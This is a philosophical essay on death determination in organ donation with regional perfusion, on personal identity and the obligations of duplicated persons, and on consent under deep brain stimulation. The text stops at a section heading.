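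*The ethics of donation and transplantation* objects that this makes a present state depend on a predicted future event, which suggests backward causation. That objection seems too strong, because whether a voyage was a ship's last also depends on what happens later, yet later events don't change the voyage itself. But being the last isn't a physical feature of a voyage, and if being dead is similar, a doctor can't fully establish it by examining the body.

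The American statute requires the loss of circulation to be "irreversible". *When are you dead enough to be a donor?* points out that circulation can often still be restored after five minutes or substantially longer, and that defenders of donation almost always concede this. They reply that "irreversible" should mean "permanent" here, as it already does in medical practice. For example, a doctor who finds no pulse in a patient dying of cancer doesn't attempt CPR to prove that it would fail.

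*Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, a call for a moratorium on such donation, rejects this comparison because the dead donor rule requires knowing whether a patient is dying or already dead. The cancer patient's doctor can safely declare death ten minutes early because nobody will do anything to the patient in that time that would matter if he were alive, whereas a donor's surgeons are about to operate. Ordinary practice shows that permanence is good enough for ordinary purposes, but it leaves open whether permanence is good enough for removing organs.

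### How the procedure works

Organs deteriorate once blood stops reaching them. Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) limits the damage by pumping warm, oxygenated blood through part of the donor's body after doctors have declared death. Spanish surgeons first used it in 1989, according to *Systematic review to assess the possibility of return of cerebral and cardiac* activity. Details vary between countries, but the sequence is roughly this:

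1. Doctors and the family decide to withdraw life support because they see no hope of a meaningful recovery. They must decide this independently of any donation.
2. Doctors withdraw the support and the heart stops. A catheter in an artery confirms that blood no longer pulses. Brain function disappears within about 30 seconds.
3. Everyone waits without touching the patient, for five minutes in many programmes and up to thirty in parts of Europe, in case the heart restarts by itself. In a large study, the longest delay before a heart did so was 4 minutes 20 seconds.
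4. A doctor who has no part in the transplant declares death.
5. Surgeons block the route to the head. For abdominal organs alone, they close the aorta, the body's main artery, with a clamp or an inflated balloon. If they also want the heart or lungs perfused, they close the three large arteries that branch from the arch of the aorta towards the head and arms.
6. A machine draws out blood, warms it, adds oxygen and pumps it back. In the version that includes the chest, the heart can start beating again inside the donor.

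The pumping typically lasts one to two hours. In France, it begins after about twenty minutes without circulation, according to *cDCDD and Heart Procurement* (Le Dorze, Charpentier and colleagues, 2025).

Transplant surgeons have good reasons to want NRP. *The Evolving Role of Extracorporeal In Situ Perfusion Technology* (Hammond, Franklin and Franklin, 2025) describes a British analysis in which NRP tripled the odds that surgeons could use a donor's liver, although only 163 of the 4,716 donors had undergone it. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, and about twelve die each day because of the organ shortage.

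### Whether the pump cancels the declaration

"It's taking organs from people who are no longer dead," the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross said of NRP in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). The argument behind this can be set out in four steps:

1. The doctor declared the donor dead on the ground that her circulation had permanently stopped.
2. Circulation has permanently stopped only if nobody will restart it.
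3. The surgeons restart it.
4. So the ground of the declaration was false.

This conclusion is stronger than Ross's. If permanence concerns the future, the donor had never met the standard for death, so the pump did not bring her back from the dead. The team may well have planned the pumping before the doctor declared her dead. A standard of "irreversible" loss would be even harder to meet, since a pump can't restore what is irreversibly gone. And if she was alive, removing her organs would kill her, which threatens the second half of the dead donor rule too.

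Defenders reject the first step. On their view, circulation matters because the brain needs it, and a stopped heart is only one way to lose brain function. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026) defines death as the permanent absence of brain function, whether it follows from a lack of blood, a devastating brain injury or both. By this definition, blood moving below a clamp doesn't change whether the donor is dead, and the donor's beating heart is no more a sign of life than the heartbeat of a brain-dead patient on a ventilator.

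It is a good reply, but it doesn't match American law, since the statute's circulatory standard doesn't specify circulation to the brain. *Extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation dissemination and integration with organ preservation in the USA* notes that the drafters probably did not foresee regional perfusion. In 2022, Alexander Capron and Alexandra Glazier, one of Procaccio's co-authors, argued that NRP and the US legal standards are not aligned.

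The reply also relies heavily on the clamp. Before the pump starts, the donor's brain gets no blood because her heart has stopped, but afterwards it gets none because surgeons are keeping blood out. Le Dorze and colleagues acknowledge that this can look like ensuring that death occurs instead of confirming that it has. The wording is evidently sensitive. A European panel voted for a statement that surgeons must "block" all blood flow to the brain, and Miñambres, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) use in controlled donation*, later changed the wording because "block" implies a different intent.

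Defenders can answer the charge of harm fairly well. Without NRP, no blood would reach the donor's brain, and with a working clamp none does, so NRP and the clamp together leave her brain as it would have been. Whether she was already dead is a separate question, and Le Dorze and colleagues seem to answer it with two standards. They define death as the loss of consciousness and of all brainstem reflexes, but they also hold that slight blood flow to the back of the brain would not undermine the declaration of death, since it could never restore consciousness. Such flow might still restore some brainstem function, which would matter under their definition. In practice they are more cautious than their argument requires, and would stop the procurement if the donor's pupils reacted or her diaphragm moved and surgeons couldn't correct the cause.

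### What the European panels agreed

The European Society for Organ Transplantation held its consensus conference in Bucharest in October 2024 and published the results in 2026. Expert panels rated statements from 1 to 9 over two rounds, and a statement passed if at least 75% of respondents gave it 7 or more. The panel on death had 42 members from 18 countries in the first round.

That panel agreed on the brain-based concept of death, "permanent" as the standard and a minimum wait of five minutes. It also upheld the dead donor rule, even for people who would like surgeons to begin removing organs before they die. In the panel's view, NRP complies with the rule provided that surgeons prevent blood from restoring brain function. But the panel did not recommend that every country adopt the brain-based concept as its definition of death, and it could not settle the clinical criteria.

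The panel accepted that five minutes without circulation rules out a spontaneous restart, and that death can then be established if nobody intervenes. A further examination should therefore add nothing, yet only a minority agreed that doctors could do without one, and no proposal for what it should include reached the threshold. Procaccio and colleagues suggest that some panellists were unclear about the role of the five minutes in confirming permanence. Others may have wanted a safeguard, which is understandable when surgery starts almost immediately.

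More than 90% of the NRP panel rejected the usual arguments for prohibiting the procedure, but this is weak evidence that the arguments fail. The organisers chose the 31 panellists for their experience with NRP, 71% of them were transplant surgeons, and Miñambres and colleagues acknowledge the likely bias. The panel's technical doubts are more informative because they run against its members' interests. The panel did not accept that tying off the arteries to the head is enough on its own when the chest is perfused. It accepted the combination of clamping or tying the arteries, cutting them and draining the ends as sufficient, but couldn't agree on whether surgeons should have to cut them. For abdominal NRP, it advised against cutting the aorta before the pump starts, although American surgeons now have to do so.

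### The American policy

In July 2025 Hammond and colleagues could still describe blood reaching the brain despite the clamps as a hypothetical concern. Three small studies had looked for such flow, using ultrasound, pressure measurements inside the skull and a radioactive tracer, and found none. But small studies can't exclude a rare failure. The pressure study had ten patients, and even a procedure that failed a quarter of the time would succeed in all ten patients in about one of every eighteen such studies.

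That November the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US organ system, told its members that it had verified reports of such events. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) describes them as extremely rare and lists a failed clamp, an unusual layout of the donor's arteries, and an unnoticed side route for blood as possible causes. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported cases to the government, told NPR that teams had seen "signs of life".

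HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees the network, had already ordered it to form a workgroup on NRP. On 6 November 2026 the network's board approved the first phase of the country's first national policy on the procedure, effective 6 December. Surgeons must clamp the vessels leading to the head and cut them open above the clamp, a step the network calls venting. Any blood that gets past the clamp drains out through the opening, so no pressure drives it into the brain.

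The policy also recommends against drugs that paralyse the donor. OPTN's president explained in an earlier letter, *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, that these drugs could hide an attempt to breathe, which would be one sign that blood had reached the brain. If signs of life appear, the donor should return immediately to the care of her own medical team.

Deciding what counts as a sign of life is harder. At a meeting in June 2026, the workgroup debated whether diaphragm movement shows that blood is reaching the brain or could be a spinal reflex, and found that the literature doesn't fully resolve this. According to OPTN's minutes, the workgroup agreed that the procurement team should pause and let the patient's clinical team reassess her.

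In January the workgroup had decided against requiring continuous brain monitoring, though it might seem the obvious safeguard. According to OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026), members thought that no available method was sufficiently feasible or validated, and that monitoring could give false reassurance. They also noted that there was no clear clinical response if a monitor suggested brain activity. The first two reasons are technical and may be sound, but the third is more troubling. Possible brain activity in an ordinary patient would be a reason to treat her as alive, and a team that doesn't know how to respond to it in a donor hasn't settled what the donor's status would be.

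Morgan doubts that the policy adds much protection, since most surgeons already clamp and vent, and she objects that the board acted on an emergency basis before the public could comment. The bioethicist Matthew DeCamp told NPR that the policy puts "the cart before the horse" because the fundamental issues remain unresolved. Raymond Lynch, HRSA's director of transplantation, replies that NRP is ethical and is safe when done properly. These positions are partly compatible. Venting is worth doing because it can make brain reperfusion much less likely, but it doesn't resolve Ross's objection, which applies even when the clamps work.

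### The pig experiments

Doctors could try to avoid the dispute by waiting until the loss of brain function is irreversible. Two experiments at Yale University suggest that this point may come later than people had assumed, and that it can change.

In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem* (2019), Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues studied 32 brains from pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected brains to the BrainEx system, which pumped a blood substitute through them at body temperature for six hours. The brains used oxygen and glucose again, their blood vessels responded to drugs, and neurons in slices of the tissue could fire. Brains without this treatment decayed. The researchers saw no organised electrical activity across a whole brain, but their solution contained a drug that dampens nerve firing, so the experiment can't show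 whether such activity could have returned without it.

Andrijevic, Vrselja and colleagues extended the method to the whole body in *Cellular recovery after prolonged warm ischaemia of the whole body* (2022). They stopped the hearts of anaesthetised pigs, waited an hour, and connected the animals for six hours to either ordinary ECMO or a new system, OrganEx, whose fluid included drugs to protect cells and suppress nerve activity. OrganEx restored circulation more fully than ECMO, reduced cell death and revived some cellular functions in the heart, liver, kidneys and brain. The hearts regained some electrical activity and could contract. Some pigs moved their heads and necks when the researchers injected a dye for imaging, though brain recordings showed no organised activity.

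Neither experiment restored consciousness or anything close to it, and a brain can contain living cells without working. But Bernat's definition ties "irreversible" to known technology. Under that definition, some cellular functions in a pig's brain four hours after death were irreversibly lost in 2018 but not in 2020, only because the technology had improved. So "irreversible" depends on what people can do, much as "permanent" depends on what they will do. A rule that made surgeons wait for irreversibility would need revising whenever resuscitation improved, and the organs might not survive the wait.

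### A condition that surgeons must maintain

Defining death as the permanent loss of brain function removes the conflict between a beating heart and a declaration of death, but it presupposes that blood will not return to the brain. Once a heart had stopped for good, this used to be true without anyone having to act. During NRP, surgeons have to make it true for each donor by blocking each vessel that supplies the brain. Suppose a doctor declares death at 10:05, a clamp slips at 10:40, and the donor then tries to breathe. Because permanence depends on what happens later, the declaration was wrong at 10:05 even though the doctor measured everything correctly, and no better bedside test could have prevented the error.

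A repair of this kind can still be useful. It is more dependable when surgeons cut and drain the vessels than when they only clamp them, though people can at least check for a slipped clamp. The brain-based definition also presupposes that any brain that stays inactive has been injured or has no blood. This presupposition is easier to miss because no current procedure tests it.

Suppose surgeons used something like OrganEx on a human donor, letting the fluid reach her brain along with a drug that kept her neurons from firing. Her brain function would be absent, and would stay absent if the surgeons never withdrew the drug. She would then count as dead under a literal reading of "permanent absence of brain function", even if only the drug kept her brain from recovering. The European panel's recommendations would forbid this procedure because they rule out interventions that could restore blood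 flow to the brain. But that prohibition is a rule about what surgeons may do, separate from the definition of death, and without it the definition would have an unacceptable result.

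## Copying a person

Anna's bank can ask her to repay a loan from ten years ago because she is the person who borrowed the money. Such a debt presupposes that persons are unique, and until now, when two people have claimed to be the same person, at least one of them has been wrong. In the 1550s a Frenchman, Arnaud du Tilh, took the name of Martin Guerre, who had gone to war, and lived with Guerre's wife and children for three years. According to Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, the real Guerre then came home and faced him at a trial, and the authorities hanged du Tilh. Everyone understood the question of which man was Guerre, though it was hard to answer.

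An exact copy of Anna would sincerely believe that she was Anna, so she would not be an impostor. People could know every detail of how the copying worked and still disagree about who owed the money.

### Why one person can't be two

Two new billiard balls can be the same in the sense of being exactly alike, but there are still two of them. The bank cares about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, list three principles that numerical identity obeys:

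- x = x (reflexivity)
- if x = y, then y = x (symmetry)
- if x = y and y = z, then x = z (transitivity)

Suppose that Anna (A) somehow becomes two women, Beth (B) and Clara (C), who have equally good claims to be her. If both claims are true, a contradiction follows:

1. A = B and A = C.
2. B = A, by symmetry.
3. B = C, by transitivity, from B = A and A = C.
4. But B ≠ C, since Beth can be in Paris while Clara is in Rome.

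So Beth and Clara can't both be Anna, though they can both resemble her without being the same woman.

In 1956 Bernard Williams used this reasoning against the idea that having someone's memories is enough to be that person. He imagined a man, Charles, who wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories, all of them accurate. If this could happen to Charles, it could happen at the same time to his brother Robert, and they can't both be Fawkes. Since neither has the better claim, neither is Fawkes. Charles's connection to Fawkes is the same whether or not Robert also has the memories, so Williams concluded that Charles isn't Fawkes even when he alone has them. In Williams's view, being the same person also requires having the same body.

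The last step assumes that whether Charles is Fawkes can't depend on what happens to Robert. That is plausible, but it is also a problem for physical views, because physical continuity can branch too. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes an imaginary operation that transplants each hemisphere into a different empty head. The people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, each have half of the original brain and the memories that go with it. If the surgeons had destroyed one hemisphere and transplanted the other, most people who think a person goes where her brain goes would say the original person had survived.

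### Ways to avoid the contradiction

The most common solution is to add a condition that rules out branching. On this view, a future person is Anna only if she is psychologically continuous with Anna and nobody else is. Neither Beth nor Clara meets the condition, so Anna stops existing when she divides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this has odd results. A patient would survive if surgeons saved half of her brain but die if they saved both halves and put them in different heads. If copying mental states counts as continuity, a technician could kill someone without touching her, by copying her brain state into another brain.

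Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory (1981) avoids some of this. As Woike and colleagues explain it, a later person is Anna only if she is close enough to Anna and closer than any rival, and if two rivals tie, neither is Anna. So if a machine leaves Anna's body alone and builds a copy across the room, the woman in the old body can still be Anna. Nozick also thought that no single measure of closeness is correct, and that how people weigh body, memory and character helps determine who they will be. That may suit Anna when she thinks about her own future, but it is a poor rule for her bank, which would need to know how she weighs these things to decide who owes her debts.

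David Lewis defended a more surprising answer in 1976, that there were two people all along and "Anna" named both of them. He took a person to be a series of short-lived stages linked by psychological continuity, much as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and on his view Beth and Clara shared their stages before the split. This removes the contradiction, because one person never became two.

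On Lewis's view, the number of people in a room today depends on what surgeons do next year. Parfit raised a different problem. Suppose that Clara dies soon after the split and Beth lives on. Before the split, the two women share every thought, including the wish to survive, so it is unclear how Beth could get what she wanted and Clara not. Lewis replied that the shared wish must be for at least one of them to survive. This is consistent, but few people who hope to survive an operation have that in mind. The view also has awkward legal results, such as that Anna's husband would turn out to have married two women at his wedding.

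### Parfit on what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a teletransporter that scans his body on Earth, destroys it, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and feels that he has travelled. Parfit then imagined a newer scanner that leaves the original body in place but damages its heart. With a few days to live, he can now talk to his replica on Mars, and it seems clear that they are two people. "When I pinch myself, he feels nothing," Parfit wrote, in a passage that Weaver and Turri quote in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*.

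Most people would find this a terrible situation. Parfit argued that it is about as good as ordinary survival, and he used division to support the claim:

1. If surgeons transplant only the left half of my brain, my relation to Lefty contains everything that matters in survival.
2. If they also transplant the right half, my relation to Lefty stays the same.
3. So that relation still contains everything that matters.
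4. But I can't be both Lefty and Righty, and I have no reason to think that I am one rather than the other.
5. So what matters in survival isn't identity.

Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, which he called Relation R. One person can stand in Relation R to two others, and the relation normally coincides with identity only because people don't divide.

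The argument is strong about Lefty's inner life. A patient offered this operation has no obvious reason to pay for the destruction of the second half. But Righty's existence changes Lefty's prospects, since both expect to go home to the same house and wife. Parfit could reply that this is merely bad luck, like having a twin who wants your job. The problem is harder to dismiss for someone who cares about having a place in other people's lives that nobody else has.

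Parfit didn't always treat two streams of consciousness as two people, because how he counted people depended partly on the purpose of counting them. Weaver and Turri recount his 1971 example, in which he imagines being able to disconnect the halves of his brain at will. In a mathematics exam he splits his mind, works on a problem in two ways at once, then reunites it to write down the answer. He thought it natural to say that he had done both pieces of work, because there was only one body and the mind soon reunited. If the two streams had separate bodies that could live at opposite ends of the earth, he saw no point in still speaking of one person.

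In another of Parfit's arguments, the combined spectrum, scientists replace some percentage of his cells with new ones modelled on Greta Garbo's, changing his memories and character to match. At 0% he plainly survives, and at 100% they have destroyed him and built a replica of Garbo. If there is a yes-or-no answer to whether he survives in every case in between, then for some number k he survives the replacement of k% of his cells but not of k + 1%. Parfit found it hard to believe that a few cells could make that difference, and he called the question "empty" in the middle cases. Only one person wakes up in each case, so a rule against branching wouldn't help. The concept also depends on the background condition that nobody gradually turns into somebody else.

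### What Anna's copies would owe

Suppose a machine scans Anna, destroying her body, and builds two exact copies of her, Beth and Clara. Anna owed a bank 10,000 dollars, had promised to care for her elderly father, and was married to Tom. She had also committed a robbery, for which she would have gone to prison for four years. Two rules could determine whether Beth and Clara take on her obligations. Under the first, anyone who continues a person's life takes them on. Under the second, a successor does so only if there is exactly one, so Anna has legally died. Both rules fit every real case, and nobody has had to choose between them because no real person has had two such successors.

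**Debt.** Treating Anna as dead would let the bank claim on her estate, but if she left nothing, the bank would lose its money. Debtors could then escape their debts by copying themselves, so the first rule seems better. The bank is still owed only 10,000 dollars, because that is what it lent. Collecting 10,000 from each woman would give it 20,000, while limiting each woman's share to 5,000 would leave it short if Clara went bankrupt. Courts already apply joint and several liability to people who borrow together. The bank can collect from either woman until it has 10,000 dollars in total, and whoever has paid more than her share can recover the difference from the other. The concept of debt settles how much the bank should get, and a sharing rule can settle how the women divide it.

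**Promise.** Care is harder to divide than money, but the father can choose Beth, Clara or both, because someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it or accept a substitute. Until he chooses, it makes sense to hold both women to the promise, as we would two sisters who had made it together, since otherwise each could leave the work to the other. They can then split the cooking and the hospital visits. Sharing the work helps less if he wanted the company of his only daughter and can't regard either woman as her.

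**Marriage.** Tom married one person, and in most countries the law allows him only one wife. If both women are his wife, he has two wives without having married again. If neither is, he is a widower, although both women remember marrying him. Splitting the week between them would replace the marriage with a different relationship. Tom's original consent can't settle the matter, since nobody asked him about this situation. The three of them would have to make a new agreement, and a legislature would have to decide which agreements to recognise. A society that already permits plural marriage might find this easier.

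**Punishment.** Beth and Clara both remember planning the robbery, and both still have the character that led to it. If each serves four years, the state imposes eight years of prison for a four-year crime. If each serves two, the total is right, but each woman gets out after half the time a court thought necessary to protect the public. If neither serves any, robbers will have a reason to copy themselves to avoid prison. Someone who thinks that punishment should protect the public has reason to confine both women for the full term. A retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, must first decide whether a woman built last week can deserve prison for a robbery last year. How to divide the sentence therefore depends on what punishment is for.

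**Vote.** Beth and Clara are two people, whether or not either is Anna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of how many people there are at one time from the question of who is who over time, and "one person, one vote" depends mainly on the first. So the rule seems to give them two votes. Some details would need settling, such as whether a woman who has existed for only a week meets the voting age, and whether Clara can vote if Anna had already sent in a postal ballot. The more serious problem is that a candidate could make 10,000 copies of herself before an election. Officials could still apply the rule, just as the shopkeeper could still weigh cheese that kept changing size, but the count would no longer show what a community of separate people wanted.

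Some of this gets easier if the machine leaves Anna's body unharmed and builds only Clara. People can then treat the woman in the old body as Anna, with her debts, her husband and her prison sentence. But that also means releasing Clara, who is just as likely as Anna to rob someone. If nobody recorded which woman stepped out of which box, there would still be a fact about who was who, but neither woman could know it, and a court that required proof of guilt might have to free both. The problem would be missing evidence, as in the Guerre case, and better records would prevent it.

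### Whether imaginary cases can prove anything

Several philosophers distrust this way of arguing. Quine objected in 1972 that asking what sameness of person logically requires in unprecedented circumstances treats words as having a force beyond what past needs gave them. Kathleen Wilkes argued in *Real People* (1988) that stories about people who split leave out too much. If people could divide like amoebae, families, property and punishment would be different, and readers of a brief story can't know what they would think in that world. As Weaver and Turri put the general worry, someone who wants to know what makes a heart a heart should consult an anatomy textbook.

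Tamar Gendler objects more specifically to Parfit. She allows that someone about to divide might reasonably care about both successors, though neither would be the same person as the original. But she denies that this shows that identity is unimportant in ordinary life. People may care about Relation R in cases of division because it normally comes with identity, just as someone can treasure a photograph because of the person in it.

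Parfit replied that he wanted to find out what people believe about themselves, and that imaginary cases reveal this because people react to them strongly. He seems right about the reactions, but this doesn't answer Quine, because a strong reaction to the teletransporter may be a habit formed in a world without one. The critics are therefore right to doubt that the concept "same person" already settles the case of Beth and Clara. Parfit's argument about the second hemisphere doesn't depend on the concept settling that case, however. It concerns what a patient has reason to want, which she can work out without first deciding who Lefty is. Quine's point implies that if such a machine were ever built, people would have to decide what to do about Anna's debt, but it doesn't help them make that decision.

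Copying is already routine for software, which weakens the complaint that such cases are too remote. A company can run one trained language model in thousands of conversations at once, and philosophers including David Chalmers and Christopher Register have asked what counts as the individual in this case. It could be the trained model, a program running on particular machines, or a single conversation. The second option looks weakest, since one machine can serve many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. The choice between the other two may depend on why we are asking. A commitment made in one conversation may not affect the others, whereas retraining the model changes how it behaves in all of them.

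People's reactions may also contradict one another. In 1970 Williams described two procedures that are alike in important ways. In one, a person's psychology moves to a new body, and the person seems to go with it. In the other, someone wipes your mind and then tortures your body, and it seems that you should dread the pain. If both reactions are right, psychological continuity is both necessary and unnecessary for survival. In 2010 Nichols and Bruno found some evidence that people have both reactions, though the effect for the first was modest. On a scale from 0 to 9, people's average agreement that the person survived was 5.95 when the psychology carried over and 4.09 when it didn't.

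*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes newer experiments that found no such inconsistency. The paper's explanation is that people require very little to count someone as surviving, so they can count both of Williams's procedures as survival. This gives some support to philosophers who use these cases, but the first experiment excluded 784 of its 1,517 participants, mostly for failing attention and comprehension checks. People can also judge a case consistently even when their concept is not fit to handle it.

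### What philosophers and other people answer

Philosophers disagree about even the simple teletransporter, which makes only one replica. *Who Are You?* (Carroll 2009) reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 36.1% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives and 31.1% towards the view that the traveller dies. The remaining third gave some other answer. In 2020 the organisers surveyed a broader group, of whom 1,785 took part. Among those who answered this question, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death. These figures don't show that philosophers have become more pessimistic, because the later survey covered more departments and its percentages exclude people who skipped the question.

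The 2020 survey also asked about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Only 27.5% thought the person would survive, and 54.2% thought she would die. Yet the most popular general theory of personal identity was a psychological view, with 43.7%, against 19.1% for a biological view. Some philosophers who hold a psychological view must therefore think that a digital emulation doesn't preserve the right kind of continuity. Cleeveley (2024) argues that we can accept both answers about the teletransporter, because "I" can refer to either a thinking person, who would survive, or a human animal, which would not.

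The survey had no question on duplication, but psychologists and experimental philosophers have asked the public about such cases. Weaver and Turri told American participants about Derek, who uses a teletransporter to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars at the same time. A man steps out on each planet and gets a hug from the woman there. Of the 50 people who read this version, 70% said that Derek had hugged both women, and 56% ticked both planets when asked where he was. Results were similar for a version in which doctors put the halves of Derek's brain into two new bodies. In further versions, people still placed him in both locations after a week and after the two bodies had changed in different ways. Weaver and Turri conclude that the ordinary concept of a person allows someone to be in two places at once.

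De Freitas and Rips doubted this. In their first experiment, participants judged who "you" are at the end of a story in which scientists copy them. When the original was still alive and the story described the copy only from outside, 87% chose the original and the other 13% chose both. The table shows how much the answers depended on whether the original was still there.

| Case | People who read it | Chose "both" |
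|---|---|---|
| Derek travels to Venus and Mars at once (Weaver and Turri) | 50 | 70% |
| Halves of Derek's brain go into two new bodies (Weaver and Turri) | About 50 | 73% |
| Scientists copy you and the original lives (De Freitas and Rips) | 84 | 13% |
| Derek arrives at two houses: who is Derek? (De Freitas and Rips) | 138 | 62% |
| Same story: who can get into bed with Derek's wife? (De Freitas and Rips) | 131 | 57% |

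When one candidate is clearly closer, most people choose that one, as Nozick would. When the candidates tie, Nozick would say that neither is Derek, but most people say that both are.

De Freitas and Rips argue that people who answer "both" don't really think of one person as two. They point to the drop from 62% to 57% when the question was about Derek's wife. With groups this size, a five-point gap could easily arise by chance. The significant result they report comes from a regression that compares "both" with another answer. The question is also strange because it doesn't mention what the wife wants.

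In their last experiment, De Freitas and Rips asked 103 people to imagine being in both houses at once and then to choose a picture of what they had managed to imagine. Only 26% reported two simultaneous consciousnesses. The rest reported a single consciousness that flipped between the scenes, watched them side by side or saw them superimposed. This shows that most people can't picture being two people, but it is little evidence of whether they believe it's possible. The researchers note that people accept that a fourth spatial dimension is possible even though they can't visualise it.

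People's choices were also easy to shift. When the story described waking up as the copy, 33% identified with the copy alone, compared with 6% when it didn't. In another experiment's story, scientists killed the original and later revived it. Of the participants who had first identified with the copy, 41% switched to "both", 23% to the original, and 34% stayed with the copy. If people had a firm concept that covered these cases, a change of viewpoint should matter less than this.

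Woike and colleagues first asked about money, without using the word "same". In their scenario, an accident in space turns the participant into two people. One might inherit the participant's memories, for example, while the other inherits their body or friends. The 704 participants divided $100,000 in compensation between the two, and gave more to the person with the original memories or personality. Body, friends and possessions had no clear effect. The most common choice was an equal split, especially when memory and personality went to different people. Equal splits may just show that people apply a sharing rule when dividing money, as a parent might when she divides an estate between two children without thinking that she is both of them. Some researchers instead treat equal splits as evidence that people identify with both successors.

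Wording is a problem throughout this research because "same person" and "different person" have several ordinary uses, as Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022) warn in *One but not the same*. A man who says that his wife became a different person after the war is still talking about his wife. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) found a related gap among 289 Americans who read about a patient with a brain transplant. Participants thought that she had changed more if she had lost her conscience than if she had forgotten how to swim, but which ability she had lost made no difference to whether they thought she still had to repay her bank loan. Overall, 87% said that she did.

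Protzko and colleagues then asked about obligations directly, using a case in which surgeons swap two people's brains. The swap separates each brain from its original body without copying either. In a sample of 1,500 American adults, the answers of those who understood the story varied by obligation. For a fine, 35% put the whole burden on the person with the offender's brain and 26% on the person with his body. For a prison sentence, 41% put it all on the person with the brain and 11% on the person with the body. Asked who could sleep with the offender's spouse, 26% chose only the person with the brain and 21% only the person with the body. Most of the others divided the obligation or privilege in some way.

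Many people therefore seem willing to make the body pay a fine but are much less willing to imprison it for what someone else's brain decided. That fits the suspicion that "the same person" had been covering several different things at once, as "dead" had before the ventilator. In a further study, 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers, who had experience with real obligations, divided in much the same way as the public, though they were somewhat more likely to make the body pay the fine.

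## Consent under brain stimulation

After deep brain stimulation (DBS), a patient is clearly still one person, and the same person as before, though her wishes may have changed. Doctors use DBS mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and in psychiatry for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that hasn't responded to other treatment. According to *Losing Meaning*, the stimulator sits in the patient's chest and can be adjusted or turned off with a remote control.

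### The conditions of consent

Medical ethics usually sets three conditions for valid consent: information, capacity and voluntariness. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) applies them to deep brain stimulation. The doctor must explain how well the treatment works and what its risks are, and check that the patient has understood. The patient must be mentally competent, which a severe psychiatric disorder can put in doubt. Someone who joins a trial should do so because she wants to, without pressure from her partner or family.

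Consent presupposes a fourth, usually unstated condition, which is that the treatment must not produce the will that approves it. Consent to the first operation always meets this condition because stimulation has not yet begun. A surgeon who destroys a small piece of brain tissue to stop a tremor needs consent only once. But *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) points out that DBS patients must decide repeatedly whether to continue and at what setting. They may well make these decisions with the current on, and if the current has changed what a patient wants, it may also have caused her to agree to further treatment.

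In psychiatry, doctors may intend such an effect. Pugh and colleagues discuss possible targets for DBS in anorexia. Stimulation that strengthened a patient's control over her compulsions would help her do what she already wanted. Stimulation of the brain's reward system might instead make food rewarding whether or not this fitted her goals. She might well be glad of the result, but because her gladness would be partly what the doctors had set out to cause, it would be weak evidence that she had been right to agree.

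### The Dutch patient

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes the best-known case. Three years after receiving a brain stimulator, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. He was no longer mentally competent, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood, insight and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting that restored his competence and also kept his movement acceptable.

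The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. His doctors considered him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him to choose then. He chose the ward and was legally committed there, in accordance with his wishes. This returned him to a state in which he would not have been competent to make that choice.

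*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) describes two readings of his decision. Walter Glannon found it paradoxical that an autonomous decision should take away the patient's capacity to make later ones. Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more authentic with the stimulation on. But he may simply have wanted to get out of bed, and Richter calls Kraemer's reading speculative because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything the patient said.

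The ordinary conditions of consent settle much of this case. With the current on, the man lacked capacity, so only the choice he made with it off could count, and the current had not produced that choice. Surgical patients also lose capacity under general anaesthetic, and nobody thinks the surgeon should wake them to ask again. But unlike an anaesthetised patient, who has no wishes for a few hours, this man would have wishes for years, and the ward's staff would sometimes have to overrule them. His doctors could also restore his capacity by turning down the current, so they had to decide whether to ask him again, and how often.

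The decision would have been harder if he had been competent in both states and wanted different things in each.

### Wishes that a device may have caused

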